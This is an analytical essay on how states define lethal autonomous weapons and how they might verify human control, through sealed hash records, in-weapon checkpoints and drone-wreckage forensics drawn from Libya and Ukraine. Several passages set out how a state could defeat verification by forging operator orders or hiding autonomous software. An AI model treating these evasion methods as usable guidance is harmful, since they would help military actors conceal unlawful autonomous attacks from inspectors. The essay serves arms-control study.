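The experts argued over the same point in their final week. Their text excludes weapons sent against a specific target or a "specific group of targets." According to the United Nations transcript, Bangladesh preferred "a group of specific targets" because the first wording might let a machine pick individuals within a category, while the second makes clear that a human has chosen each one. The chair kept the first wording but explained on the last day, also according to the United Nations transcript, that it means a grouping determined by the people planning or carrying out the attack, such as a particular formation they have identified. If they name only a class of targets and the system decides which objects to attack, the weapon is autonomous. On this reading, a drone sent to attack any tank in the valley is autonomous, but one sent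 against a particular column of six tanks probably is not.

Ireland saw another gap in the exclusion. An operator may have identified the column correctly at launch, but that judgment becomes less reliable the longer and farther the weapon flies. Brazil proposed tying the exclusion to the time and circumstances of the attack.

The word "intervention" leaves unclear whether supervision counts. A sailor watching an automatic gun can switch it off, but the gun fires without the sailor doing anything. Under the American directive, such a weapon is autonomous and "operator-supervised." It would fall outside China's definition, which requires that nobody be able to stop the weapon.

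States disputed "engage" mainly because of the word "lethal" in the weapons' official name. South Korea suggested adding "with lethal force" to the characterization. Panama objected that the laws of war also protect people from injury and civilian objects from damage. The December draft covers a weapon even if it can be used without killing anyone, for example to destroy equipment.

Three further phrases concern how states may use an autonomous weapon, and none specifies anything an inspector could measure. Many governments and campaigners want "meaningful human control." The American directive instead requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." Control suggests that a person can direct or stop the weapon during the attack, whereas a commander can exercise judgment beforehand, by choosing the area, duration and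 type of target, and then let the weapon operate alone. The December draft combined the first two phrases as "context-appropriate human judgement and control," and Türkiye put on record that it did not read such language as requiring constant direct control.

### Testing the definitions on four weapons

Four types of weapon illustrate the consequences of each definition. The first is a ship's close-in defense gun, such as the American Phalanx, which in automatic mode detects incoming missiles and fires at them. The second is a loitering munition, such as Israel's Harpy, which circles over an area until it detects a radar and then dives into it. The third is a drone whose operator picks a vehicle on a screen, after which machine vision steers the drone for the last few seconds, even if jamming cuts the radio link. The fourth searches an area for people and attacks those it finds. The classifications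 of these weapons are based on the wording of each definition and are not official rulings.

| Weapon | Red Cross | United States | China | Expert group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close-in defense gun | Autonomous | Autonomous, supervised | No | Autonomous |
| Radar-seeking munition | Autonomous | Autonomous | No | Autonomous |
| Last-seconds guidance | Probably not | Semi-autonomous | No | Depends on the software |
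| Search for people | Autonomous | Autonomous | Only if it meets all five conditions | Autonomous |

The defense gun is autonomous under three of the definitions, but hardly anyone wants to ban it. The American directive exempts such defensive systems from the senior review it requires for other autonomous weapons. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, argues for a ban on autonomous weapons but would also exempt Phalanx. An incoming missile leaves a crew only seconds to react, and the gun protects a small area where few civilians are likely to be. A definition based on autonomy alone therefore needs a list of exceptions, and governments can dispute each of those too.

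The radar-seeking munition is a harder case. Its operator knows that it will attack a radar but may not know which one. If the crew sends it against a battery they have already identified, they could claim the expert group's exclusion for a specific target. But the chair also recorded that the words "is capable of" apply to the whole characterization, and that what a system was designed for does not matter. On that reading, the munition is autonomous on every mission because it could always search for other radars. Even advocates of a ban differ over this category. Altmann wrote in 2024 that weapons which search a region did not yet exist, apart from possible early models in Libya and Ukraine. That is hard to reconcile with Harpy unless a radar seeker does not count.

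Whether the drone with last-seconds guidance falls within the expert group's characterization depends on what its software does when it loses sight of the target. A human has chosen the vehicle, and the program only keeps the camera pointed at it. But if smoke hides the vehicle and the program locks onto the most similar object nearby, the drone has selected a target. Under the group's capability test, this function would bring the drone within the characterization even if the operator never intended to use the function.

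A definition of autonomy does little by itself to determine how a weapon would be regulated. The drone that searches for people is autonomous under three of the definitions, but only the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) would ban it outright. The American directive would subject it to senior review. China's list would not cover it if it had a working off switch and fixed software. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC complained that the experts' draft lacked any prohibition on autonomous weapons that target people. It was still asking for one after the November conference.

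### A difference that exists only in software

Even if governments settled all these disputes, they would still have to find out which of their rivals' drones were autonomous. As Altmann points out, a remotely operated drone and an autonomous one may differ only in their control software.

In the remotely operated version, the program highlights a possible target on the operator's screen and releases the weapon only after receiving a command. A programmer can change that condition so that, for example, the program releases the weapon when it is 90% confident that the object is a tank. A more powerful processor might raise suspicion, but a remotely operated drone also needs one for navigation and for guidance in the last seconds of flight.

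In principle, an inspector could read an uncrewed weapon's program. Altmann expects armed forces to reject this as much too intrusive, and the code would help an enemy choose camouflage or decoys. Even if the host allowed the inspection and the program had no autonomous attack function, the host could upload a different version soon after the inspector left. Altmann concludes that it is "virtually impossible" to confirm in advance that an uncrewed weapon cannot attack autonomously. He concedes this although he argues for a ban, and he thinks compliance with the ban can be checked in other ways.

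The expert group's capability test makes the difficulty worse. If the test covers only what a drone can do with its current software, an update could soon make an inspector's finding out of date. If it also covers what the drone could do after an update, the characterization would include a large share of remotely operated drones, which most governments want to keep. The chair's explanation does not address updates.

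Hardware that accepts only an approved program would help. But, as with launch controls, inspectors would have to check every drone, possibly many thousands, and rule out undeclared ones. Armed forces would also resist a lock that slowed software changes during a war, when an enemy may alter its jamming or camouflage every few weeks.

A state could therefore cheat by converting a whole fleet of remotely operated drones to autonomous operation shortly before an attack, which might leave its rival too little warning to meet Nitze's standard.

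### Limits that avoid the question of autonomy

One way to avoid the problem is to regulate what an inspector can see. Altmann considers a complete ban on armed uncrewed vehicles the best option for verification, because a vehicle built to carry weapons has visible features such as bomb bays, machine guns, or hard points under the wings for attaching bombs. Inspectors could confirm that these were absent by visiting bases and observing maneuvers, as they did under the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe. They would not need to read any code, and the host could not add these features through a software update.

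But the ban would also prohibit remotely operated weapons, and Altmann accepts that it is too late for that. Around 40 countries have armed uncrewed aircraft and will not give them up soon. Visible features are also less useful for verifying limits on small drones. A soldier can strap explosives to a commercial quadcopter built with no military features, and a loitering munition carries its warhead inside its body.

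States could instead cap size, payload or endurance. A drone that flies at 60 kilometers per hour for half an hour can cover 30 kilometers, while one that flies at 180 kilometers per hour for six hours can cover 1,080. An endurance cap would limit how far any drone could search, whatever its software did, and an inspector could estimate a drone's endurance from its battery or fuel tank. Altmann suggests a milder measure, in which states exchange photographs of their remotely operated weapons and declare the weapons' size. Either approach would let a state give rivals facts they could check in peacetime without revealing much. But a cap would allow small autonomous drones, which a state can buy in large numbers, and it would deprive armed forces of large remotely operated ones. It would work best as a limit on the damage autonomous weapons can do, and governments would have to value that limit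 enough to give up some lawful weapons.

A second approach is to ban certain targets. The ICRC proposes prohibiting autonomous weapons that are triggered by "the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons," and restricting the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars. It gives the example of a civilian bus that briefly carries soldiers and may be a lawful target while they are aboard. A weapon that strikes the bus after it has returned to civilian use would kill passengers. A tank is much less likely to change status this way.

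This rule fits the four test weapons better than a ban on autonomy does. The defense gun and the radar seeker would remain legal, subject to other limits, but the drone that searches for people would not. Lawyers would not have to decide how much human control is enough. Investigators might also find it easier to establish that a drone struck a lone person than to find out who or what selected that person.

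The proposal is worded much like the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty banning those weapons. An inspector can take a mine apart and test how much pressure sets it off, but a drone's target profile is in its software, and a state could replace a program that recognizes tanks with one that recognizes people. The warhead provides some evidence of the intended target, since an armor-piercing charge suggests a different target from one that scatters fragments, but some warheads do both. The approach makes the rule clearer and more humane, though only a little easier to verify in advance.

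The third option is to let each state check its own weapons. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires the states that have joined it to review whether a new weapon would break international law. Stop Killer Robots cites this duty to argue that the experts' provisions on reviews should become binding rules. National reviewers can read the code, watch the tests and question the engineers without revealing anything to an enemy. The December draft called for new reviews when a modification significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects or engages targets, so on paper these reviews would cover the kind of software update that defeats a foreign inspection.

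The weakness is that the state under suspicion judges itself. It decides which updates are significant, and Article 36 does not require it to publish the result. Türkiye, which has not joined the protocol, joined the consensus on the understanding that each state would conduct reviews according to its own obligations and that nothing in the report required it to share source code or training data. National reviews can still prevent violations by a government that wants to obey the law, which may matter a great deal to civilians, but they offer very little to a government that fears its rival is cheating. Altmann proposes leaving the drone's software alone and having states keep sealed records of each attack, which inspectors could check months later.

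## Checking human control after an attack through sealed records

Gubrud and Altmann (2013) first proposed sealed records in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, because no inspector can rule out a hidden autonomous mode in advance. Their proposed treaty would require an accountable human to select each target and decide on each attack. A state would have to show that a person had commanded its attacks, which is easier than showing that its weapons have no autonomous mode.

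### How the seal works

The scheme relies on hashes, which are short codes that a computer calculates from files. The same file always produces the same hash, a change of even one bit produces a different one, and nobody can work backward from the hash to the file. In Mittelsteadt's example, a common hash function reduces the 39,808 words of the Book of Genesis to 64 characters. A state can therefore hand over the hash of a combat video immediately without revealing the video. If it later substitutes a different video, the hashes will not match.

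Suppose an operator at a control station orders a drone to fire a missile at a truck. The console saves the video and sensor data shown on the operator's screen, footage of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands sent through the console, and codes identifying the operator and the responsible commander. The record begins just before the operator selects the truck and ends shortly after the order to fire. Gubrud and Altmann suggest putting the identifying codes in physical keys that the two people must guard. The weapon would not work without these keys.

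The state keeps this record in its own "black box." The console also has a "glass box," so called because its hardware and software are open to examination. The glass box calculates the hash of the record and attaches the time of the order to fire. Gubrud and Altmann call the combined hash and time a "use of force identifier."

The drone also carries a black box and a glass box. Its glass box detects the missile launch, either independently or through a signal from the weapon, and logs the time. It also logs a hash of the drone's own data, which the drone stores until the state downloads it. Immediately after the attack, the console sends its identifier over the radio link, and the drone's glass box stores it.

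Inspectors can then compare the two times. If the console logged the order at 14:03:07 and the drone logged the launch at 14:03:09, the order could have caused the launch. If the launch came first, the drone fired before anyone at that console told it to. The identifier in the drone's glass box shows that the drone was in contact with that console. But the identifier reaches the box only after the missile has launched, so inspectors can trust the order of events only if the state cannot tamper with either clock.

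An international treaty organization would collect the identifiers. Its inspectors could download them during periodic visits, when they would also check that the glass boxes worked and were properly installed. Or each control station could send its identifiers to a national server, and the organization could download them from there over a secure channel. Altmann expects the organization to wait until an attack no longer matters to the fighting before it asks for the original record. That wait might last months but probably not much more than a year. The organization would then run the record through the hash function. If the result matched the stored code, the record would be the one the state had sealed at the time, and examiners could use it to judge whether a person had chosen the target.

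In 2013, Gubrud and Altmann proposed that the organization request records of an attack only when it had enough evidence to support a suspicion. Gubrud (2014), in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, added a possible quota of random checks, and Altmann's 2024 version allows both. He suggests two grounds for suspicion: a force that reacts too fast for human operators, and a swarm that splits into more independent groups than a realistic number of operators could control. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, also recommends checking after the fact and looking for these signs. But he cautions that drones on preprogrammed GPS routes can also attack in large numbers, so how a swarm adapts to events may be more revealing than its size.

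### Weapons that destroy themselves

A loitering munition destroys its own glass box when it hits the target. For such weapons, Altmann proposes that the drone send its data to the control station immediately, before the attack. The station would store the data and calculate both hashes.

This variant is weaker because all the surviving evidence is in a control station that the state runs. In the original scheme, the state has to keep two separate devices consistent with each other, and an inspector can examine both. Jamming can also interrupt the variant's transmission, especially in the last seconds of flight. Altmann acknowledges that someone still has to devise rules for weapons that self-destruct.

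The variant might have to cover most of the attacks in a war fought with small drones. Kallenborn notes that Russia and Ukraine have each built and fielded more than a million drones, and need that many because their losses are so high. Altmann argues that the scheme would cost little, since armed forces already routinely record their remote attacks and would only have to add hashing software, glass boxes and a way to read them. That is plausible for a large drone flown from a permanent control station, but less so for a cheap quadcopter flown from a trench by a soldier who has no camera trained on the controls.

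### What a random audit would find

The organization could check a random sample of attacks rather than all of them. Suppose a state registers 5,000 attacks in a year, and 100 of them, or 2%, lack a valid record of human control. If the organization draws 150 attacks at random, the chance that all 150 have valid records is roughly 0.98^150, or about 5%. It therefore has about a 95% chance of finding at least one attack without a valid record.

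The sample does not have to grow with the number of attacks. If the state registered 500,000 attacks and 2% lacked a valid record, a sample of 150 would find at least one of them with about 95% probability. But rare violations would usually go undetected. If the state registered 5,000 attacks and only 10 lacked a valid record, the same sample would find at least one with 26% probability, and if only one did, the probability would be 3%. Random audits are therefore suited to catching a state that uses autonomous attacks routinely. To investigate one suspicious strike, the organization would need the power to demand that strike's record.

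The 95% figure is correct only if the organization has every identifier before it draws the sample. Otherwise, the state could prepare only the records it knows someone will check. Examiners must also recognize every invalid record they examine. If they recognized only half of them, the probability would drop to about 78%.

The calculation's most important assumption is that the state registers every attack. If the state registers its 4,900 properly controlled attacks and leaves out the 100 autonomous ones, the organization will find no violations even if it examines every record it has.

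### How a state might cheat

A state could keep unregistered drones without glass boxes. Gubrud and Altmann would require states to register all remotely operated weapons, and Altmann would add inspections of bases, observation of maneuvers, and searches of witness accounts and the internet. They also argue that militarily powerful autonomous weapons would need extensive development and testing, which would be hard to conceal on a large scale. This argument is reasonable for a sophisticated swarm meant to destroy major weapon systems but weak for simple drones, since Kallenborn points out that hobbyists have built autonomous paintball turrets at home.

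The scheme works better against a registered drone with a hidden autonomous program. If the drone's glass box can detect a launch by itself, the records of an autonomous attack will show a launch time but no earlier order from a console. To hide this, the state would have to disable the box, lose the drone or fake the order.

A state could fake the order because a hash shows only that nobody has changed a record since the glass box sealed it. The state could connect a targeting program to the console, let the program issue the command, and feed the glass box old footage of an operator's hands. The seal on this false record would be valid. Gubrud and Altmann concede that it is difficult to prove that a command was the action of a particular person. They aim for evidence that is hard to forge, so they want the keys, the camera and the drone's separate record. A forger would have to make all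 of these agree before the glass box sealed the record, and do it again for each attack. The soldiers involved would know, and the proposed treaty would oblige them to refuse to take part and report the violation. But this protection would be weak in a country that punishes whistleblowers.

A state might not need to forge records if its operators approve whatever the computer suggests. Gubrud and Altmann try to prevent this by requiring the commander to have enough information to tell combatants from civilians "without relying on machine assessment," and otherwise to hold fire. The operator would have to take an unmistakable action to start the attack, and a separate one to select the target if there were several candidates. Examiners could see from the records what was on the screen and how long the operator looked at it. An operator who approved 200 strikes in an hour, or one every 18 seconds,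 would be hard to defend. Examiners would still need a rule on how much thought is enough, and the Geneva draft has none. Armed forces that use software to highlight targets would probably resist the ban on relying on it.

Honest states will also lose records when an enemy jams a link or shells a command post. Suppose this happens in 5% of registered attacks. An audit of 150 attacks would then find seven or eight such losses on average. If the state also discarded the records of another 2% that were autonomous, the audit would find about three more missing, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A treaty that excused lost records would let cheaters claim that discarded records were lost in combat, but treating every loss as a violation would let an enemy make an honest state look guilty by destroying its control stations. Gubrud and Altmann propose parallel records, which would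 help when only one of the two was lost, but they do not say how many losses the organization should tolerate. Altmann lists cheating and countermeasures among the subjects that still need systematic study.

### Whether states would hand over the records

The scheme fails if a state seals its records but then refuses to release them. Altmann's answer is to let the state delay the release until the enemy can no longer use the data in the fighting. Gubrud and Altmann add that the state could reveal only selected details to an orderly inquiry. This would require a change in the method. An examiner needs the whole record to recalculate its hash, so the state would have to hash the video, the commands and the identities separately to release one without the others.

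Delaying inspection does not remove the trade-off between transparency and security. Harack and colleagues point out that human examiners would inevitably learn about the state's operations, personnel and equipment. In a long war, year-old video could still show an enemy how a sensor performs or how crews choose their targets. The video could also show an unlawful attack, so a state might refuse to release it even if it proved that a human launched the missile.

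The time stamps in a stolen database of identifiers would show how often a state attacked and when. Altmann says that such a database would provide no useful intelligence, which is true of the hashes but less so of the time stamps. Harack and colleagues suggest that a state could combine the hashes from many weapons into a single code that hides how many it is operating. But the organization would still need to know the number of attacks to draw a random sample.

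A computer could examine the records without showing them to anyone. Harack and colleagues would prefer this, but they expect it to be extremely difficult because a programmer would have to turn legal requirements into precise instructions. It is easy to write a program that checks whether an order preceded a launch, but hard to write one that decides whether an operator had enough information to attack a truck.

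Even if states release everything, the result may come too late. A government that plans to win a war in its first week has little to fear from an audit the following year, so the scheme does not meet Nitze's standard for a surprise attack. Gubrud and Altmann partly accept this. They consider their measures sufficient for a ban on autonomous weapons that attack people and nonstrategic military targets, but say that strategic threats may need stronger ones. Gubrud is confident that the risk of discovery would deter states from using fully autonomous weapons, but he gives no evidence, and deterrence would depend on how other governments responded to an adverse finding. Harack and colleagues claim more modestly that even a check years later might deter some misuse and strengthen emerging legal norms.

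### Controls inside the weapon

Other proposals would check for human control before the weapon is used. In a report on military systems such as drones, Mittelsteadt proposes opening only part of a drone to inspectors. They could examine the code and wiring of the part that releases the weapon, called the "verification zone." The rest, including the operating system, would be a secret "quarantine zone," which inspectors would assume contains AI. They would then trace the source of every instruction that reaches the weapon. If the order to fire could come from the quarantine zone, they could not certify that a human controls the weapon.

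A "checkpoint" between the zones would block forbidden instructions. It might let a navigation program send target coordinates to the weapon but stop it from sending the order to fire. Inspectors would need to understand only this short piece of code, so fewer secrets would be at risk. But Mittelsteadt expects that most existing systems are too interconnected for a checkpoint. Armed forces would have to build it into new designs and might have to accept slower performance and more exposure to hackers.

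Harack and colleagues describe a similar option in hardware. A neutral party would study a drone's design and confirm that its AI has no connection to the firing circuit. The inspector would then have to repeat the demonstration in some form for every drone of that type, and would probably learn a good deal about the weapon that is irrelevant to the agreement. An automated system elsewhere could also get around the rule by sending the firing signal by radio. The drone would then have to stay in contact with that system, though, which would make it less useful where jamming is heavy.

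Inspectors could instead look at the drone's computing power. Mittelsteadt proposes checking whether the weapon-release system contains a chip specialized for AI. He calls the check blunt and notes that an ordinary processor may be enough for a small drone. Harack and colleagues propose that the state show that the drone's processor, memory or power supply is insufficient for full autonomy. Inspectors could establish this more easily than a program's purpose, but the limit would need constant revision as software became more efficient, and it could also rule out some remotely operated drones.

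To catch software changes made after an inspection, Mittelsteadt suggests that inspectors keep a hash of the approved code and compare it with the drone's code on a later visit. A device on the drone could also calculate the hash at intervals and broadcast it. He also considers scrambling the code so that inspectors can store and compare it without understanding it. However, the US defense research agency DARPA estimated that an attacker could defeat the best existing scrambling techniques with about a day's work.

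Mittelsteadt's most unusual idea uses the faint electromagnetic radiation that computers emit when they run code. A sensor on the drone would learn the normal pattern and raise an alarm if it changed. In DARPA-funded research, a similar method detected malware more than 99% of the time, but a battlefield is a much harder setting. Mittelsteadt warns that aging chips, power lines and radar jammers could all alter the pattern. A routine software update would also change both the hash and the radiation, so inspectors would have to approve each update or ignore many alarms.

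Harack and colleagues try to solve the update problem by controlling how a state installs an AI model in a weapon, such as a drone. The two sides would first confirm through testing that the model follows the agreed rules, then load it in a facility that both had checked. The drone would encrypt the model with a key unique to its own hardware and produce a fingerprint, a code that identifies the installed model. An inspector could later read the fingerprint, perhaps even from wreckage, and confirm, without seeing the model's contents, that it was unchanged.

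In one variant, the chip would run only a model for which it had a license. In a stricter one, the hardware would permanently block any other model, which would also prevent legitimate updates. Harack and colleagues do not know of any existing hardware or facility that could do the pairing they consider least speculative, and they guess that building them might take several years of focused work. Even then, the fingerprint would identify the model but not show whether the drone waited for an operator before firing. The initial tests would have to establish that, and also cover the ordinary code around the model.

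Sealed records are more practical than pairing because they require no speculative technology, as Harack and colleagues acknowledge. They also let armed forces update their software as often as they like. But Harack and colleagues doubt that a drone on a mission lasting months could store all the data. Moving the storage to a military facility would solve that problem but make it harder to know whether the records came from the actual operation. A checkpoint in front of the firing circuit could complement the records by making a false order harder to insert. It would not address unregistered drones, which remain the largest gap in all these schemes.

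### Prospects for a trial

A 2014 presentation to the UN Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters included a diagram of the sealed-record scheme. Gubrud admitted the same year that the working paper had "not received wide recognition." iPRAW's *Verifying LAWS Regulation* (2019), a four-page brief on possible rules for lethal autonomous weapons, discussed challenges and solutions but did not present a verification regime. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence judged arms control for AI-enabled weapons "currently technically unverifiable," according to Altmann, but recommended looking for technical ways to verify future agreements.

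Altmann (2024), Harack and colleagues (2025) and Kallenborn (2025) mention no field test of the scheme and name no government that has offered to try it. Altmann wants engineers to begin by simulating the glass boxes and their communications. States would then have to cooperate in hardware trials, as Britain and Norway did when they tested ways to verify nuclear disarmament.

States could also start using sealed records before agreeing on a treaty. Altmann suggests that a trusted intermediary hold the hashes as a confidence-building measure. A government accused of letting a drone choose its own target could then publish the recording, and the intermediary could confirm that it was authentic. Participation would be voluntary, so a government could publish the recordings that cleared it and withhold the rest.

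## Drone wreckage and open-source evidence of autonomy

Sealed records would have to come from the state that carried out the attack. If it keeps none or refuses to release them, outsiders must rely on evidence such as wreckage, video and witness accounts. The best-known case concerns a Turkish drone in Libya.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) was investigating breaches of an arms embargo, not autonomous weapons. One paragraph of its 548-page report described the 2020 retreat of forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar, who were fighting Libya's Turkish-backed government. The Panel wrote that armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had "hunted down and remotely engaged" Haftar's troops and supply convoys. The Kargu-2 is a small quadcopter that dives into its target and explodes. An operator can fly it, or it can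 steer itself by machine vision. According to the Panel, the autonomous systems were programmed to attack without needing a data connection to an operator.

The Panel gave little evidence for this. The passage does not identify a specific strike, and the word "or" leaves open whether a Kargu-2 or a remotely piloted drone attacked the convoys. A footnote to that part of the report lists confidential military sources, reporting by the UN mission in Libya, two think-tank publications, the Panel's own analysis and social media commentary. The passage cites no flight log or recovered software. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) pointed out that the Panel did not say for certain that such a weapon had killed anyone. The Panel mentioned "significant casualties," but the phrase seems to refer to Haftar's air defense systems.

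The manufacturer, STM, denied that the Kargu-2 had attacked targets autonomously in Libya, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. Ismail Demir, who headed Turkey's defense procurement agency, also denied it, although Kallenborn notes that Demir acknowledged Turkish platforms could field the technology. STM had advertised the drone's onboard machine learning for use against vehicles and people.

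Specialists read the same paragraph differently. In *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Rešlová reprints an article from The Verge that quotes Kallenborn's view that the Panel "heavily implies" autonomous use. Jack McDonald of King's College London accepted that the Kargu-2 could operate autonomously but said "we don't necessarily know if it was." He also pointed out that howitzers and long-range missiles were used in the same fighting, which makes it hard to attribute casualties to any one weapon.

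McDonald's position seems right on the published evidence. Settling the case would require data from a drone that attacked, or a credible account from the people who launched it. Turkey did not give the Panel detailed answers even about arms shipments. A clearer definition of autonomy would not help much, because the unresolved question is what the Kargu-2's software did in a particular attack. Most definitions already classify the Harpy, a radar-seeking munition, as autonomous, and the Panel listed one among the weapons sent to Libya in breach of the embargo.

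### The V2U in Ukraine

Investigators had far more material on the V2U, a Russian loitering munition that Ukrainian forces have recovered repeatedly. Ukraine's military intelligence directorate published its findings on 9 June 2025. *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025) quotes the directorate's central claim that the V2U can "autonomously search for and select targets using artificial intelligence."

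The drone's main computer was a Jetson Orin, a compact module from the American company Nvidia that can run AI programs without a connection to a data center. According to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025), the drone also carried a high-quality camera, a 128-gigabyte drive, a downward-facing laser sensor and a 2.9-kilogram warhead. A router with a SIM card from a Ukrainian mobile provider let an operator fly it manually over the phone network.

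The directorate had to infer how these parts worked together, and suggested that the drone finds its way by comparing the camera's view with terrain images stored on the drive. Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone* adds that the V2U has only one GPS module, probably because Ukrainian jamming led its designers to give up on satellite navigation. This is good evidence that the V2U can navigate without an operator. It is weaker evidence of who chooses the target, since the same camera and computer could support a human pilot.

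A strike in May 2025 seemed to provide more direct evidence. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian expert who has inspected recovered V2Us, reported that seven of them attacked the village of Velykyi Burluk. In his account, they detected vehicles near a parcel depot and people at a nearby market, formed a circle and dived. Assuming that the targets were civilian and that the drones identified them on their own, the Long War Journal suggests that the AI may have misclassified civilian vehicles as military ones, or that developers may have programmed it to attack civilian vehicles because Ukrainian troops often use them.

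A third possibility is that a person chose the targets over the mobile link. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, from the American think tank CSIS, reports that V2Us intercepted in June and July 2025 contained modems for this link. Those intercepted in October and November had no modem or other external communication system. CSIS treats the May market strike as an example of autonomous target selection, but the strike took place before any of the recoveries of drones without modems that CSIS reports. The later drones are therefore stronger evidence of autonomy than the strike.

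CSIS also reports that the V2U runs YOLOv5, a widely available program that developers can train to find specific kinds of objects in images. This and the missing modem are good evidence that the later V2Us could pick targets without an operator, and CSIS concludes that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous system in combat. CSIS is more cautious about swarming. The drones have colored markings on their wings, which they may use to recognize one another by camera, but CSIS says it cannot confirm this.

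Video can also be evidence against autonomy. Ukrainian specialists who examined footage of a Russian Lancet munition hitting a fast-moving Ukrainian sea drone told CSIS that the flight path looked more like direct human control than software guidance. The Lancet's maker has credited it with hitting such targets, which might suggest that software guides the last part of the attack, and a Lancet operator has described switching on an AI feature that "takes over" in the final approach. The munition may therefore be capable of both kinds of control.

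### What each clue is worth

Kallenborn's account of the available evidence draws on a journal article on drone forensics that he wrote with Plichta. He gives explicit weights only to a missing receiver and to the presence or absence of an AI chip. The other ratings in the table are rough judgments of how much each clue should affect an investigator's conclusion.

| Evidence | What it suggests | Strength |
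|---|---|---|
| No radio receiver | Autonomous attack or preset route | Strong evidence against remote control |
| Radio receiver | Remote control was possible | Weak |
| AI chip | Autonomy was possible | Weak |
| No AI chip | No autonomous target recognition | Fairly strong |
| Flight log | Either, depending on the commands it contains | Strong for that flight |
| Stored images | Either, depending on their use | Usually weak |
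| Target-recognition software | The drone could find targets | Strong on capability, weaker on a single attack |
| Very fast reactions | No human approved each attack | Moderate |
| Large swarm that adapts to events | No human steered each drone | Moderate |
| Intercepted orders | Either, depending on what they say | Strong if authentic |
| Doctrine and public statements | Whether autonomous use is plausible | Weak |

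An AI chip in drone wreckage is weak evidence of autonomy because remotely operated drones carry them too. The Russian Molniya, whose original version cost about $300, has machine vision as standard, but it guides the drone only after an operator has locked onto a target. Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s in September 2025 alone. Ukrainian firms are developing add-on software for target recognition and the final approach that works across many kinds of drone, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* notes that many defense companies use Jetson computers because they are small and inexpensive for their power.

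Kallenborn considers the absence of an AI chip much more informative, and thinks it would be strong evidence that a drone lacks autonomous capabilities. That is probably true of drones that recognize vehicles or people on camera, though a simple program may run on an ordinary processor. It is not true of drones that home in on radar signals, like Harpy, which attacked without an operator's command long before such chips existed.

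A receiver shows only that someone could have sent the drone a command, as with the early V2Us. A flight log could show whether anyone did. If it contained an operator's command to lock onto a truck four seconds before the dive, investigators could be fairly confident that a person had chosen the truck. If the link had failed ten minutes earlier and the drone had then changed course toward a vehicle that had just arrived, the software would more likely have chosen the target. Stored images are more ambiguous. Pictures of terrain help a drone navigate, while video from its last flight might show an operator's cursor moving over the target.

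Recovered software can reveal what a weapon is able to do. An examiner who extracts the trained network can test it on pictures of tanks, ambulances and pedestrians to see which it detects. But a drone with manual and automatic modes carries the same network in both, so the examiner still needs a log or a saved setting to know which mode was active.

Clues from outside the drone are harder to collect or easier to misread. Investigators can judge reaction speed and swarm behavior only with good sensor data from the attack. An intercepted order to use autonomous mode against a named position would be strong evidence, but an intelligence service might withhold it to protect the source, and outsiders could not easily rule out forgery. Doctrine mainly helps investigators judge how plausible an allegation is before they examine the wreckage.

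### An example with invented numbers

A numerical example shows the difference between a strong clue and a weak one. Suppose investigators recover a drone and initially put the chance that it attacked autonomously at 20%. This is like picking it at random from 1,000 drones, 200 of which attacked autonomously and 800 under remote control.

They find an AI chip. If 90% of the autonomous drones and 60% of the remotely operated ones have such a chip, that makes 180 autonomous drones and 480 remotely operated ones. The chance that this drone attacked autonomously is then 180 out of 660, or about 27%. The chip has raised the estimate only slightly from 20%, even though nearly every autonomous drone has one. If they had found no chip, the chance would have fallen to 20 out of 340, or about 6%.

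Suppose instead they find that the drone has no receiver, which is true of 50% of the autonomous drones and 2% of the remotely operated ones. (A few remotely operated drones might appear to lack one because the explosion destroyed it.) That leaves 100 autonomous drones and 16 remotely operated ones, so the chance that the drone is autonomous rises to 100 out of 116, or about 86%.

But this calculation leaves out drones that fly a preset route to coordinates chosen by a person, which may also have no receiver. If 100 of the 800 other drones flew preset routes and none of those 100 had a receiver, the drones without receivers would include 100 autonomous drones, 100 on preset routes and 14 under remote control. The chance that a drone without a receiver had attacked autonomously would then be only 47%. Finding an AI chip might not distinguish an autonomous drone from one on a preset route,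 because the latter could use the chip to navigate by camera.

The conclusion also depends on the investigator's initial estimate of how many drones attack autonomously. An investigator who started at 2% would, after finding no receiver, put the chance that the drone had attacked autonomously at about 34%, even assuming that no drones flew preset routes. Two governments could therefore agree on every fact about a wreck and still disagree about whether the drone had attacked autonomously.

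### Missing data and interested captors

A drone that hits its target usually destroys much of the evidence. Investigators learn most from drones that crashed, lost power or were brought down by jamming, so the best-preserved flight logs will often come from drones that never carried out their attack. Military drones may also encrypt their data or have a self-destruct function. Kallenborn adds that examiners often have reference copies of the software in commercial drones but not in military ones. *Drone Forensics*, from the NATO-accredited air power center JAPCC, describes similar problems with homemade and heavily modified drones.

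Whoever holds the wreckage is often a party to the war. Ukraine has good reasons to study Russian drones accurately, since its soldiers have to defend against them, but also to publicize findings that make Russia look reckless or might persuade Western governments to enforce their export controls. CSIS cross-checked its sources, but its technical case on the V2U relies heavily on Ukrainian analysis, so it is not fully independent confirmation of what Ukrainian intelligence announced. The accounts also differ on small details. The directorate identified the board that holds the Nvidia module as a Leetop A203, while CSIS and the Long War Journal call it an A603. The discrepancy hardly affects the case for autonomy, but a neutral laboratory with access to the drones could resolve it quickly.

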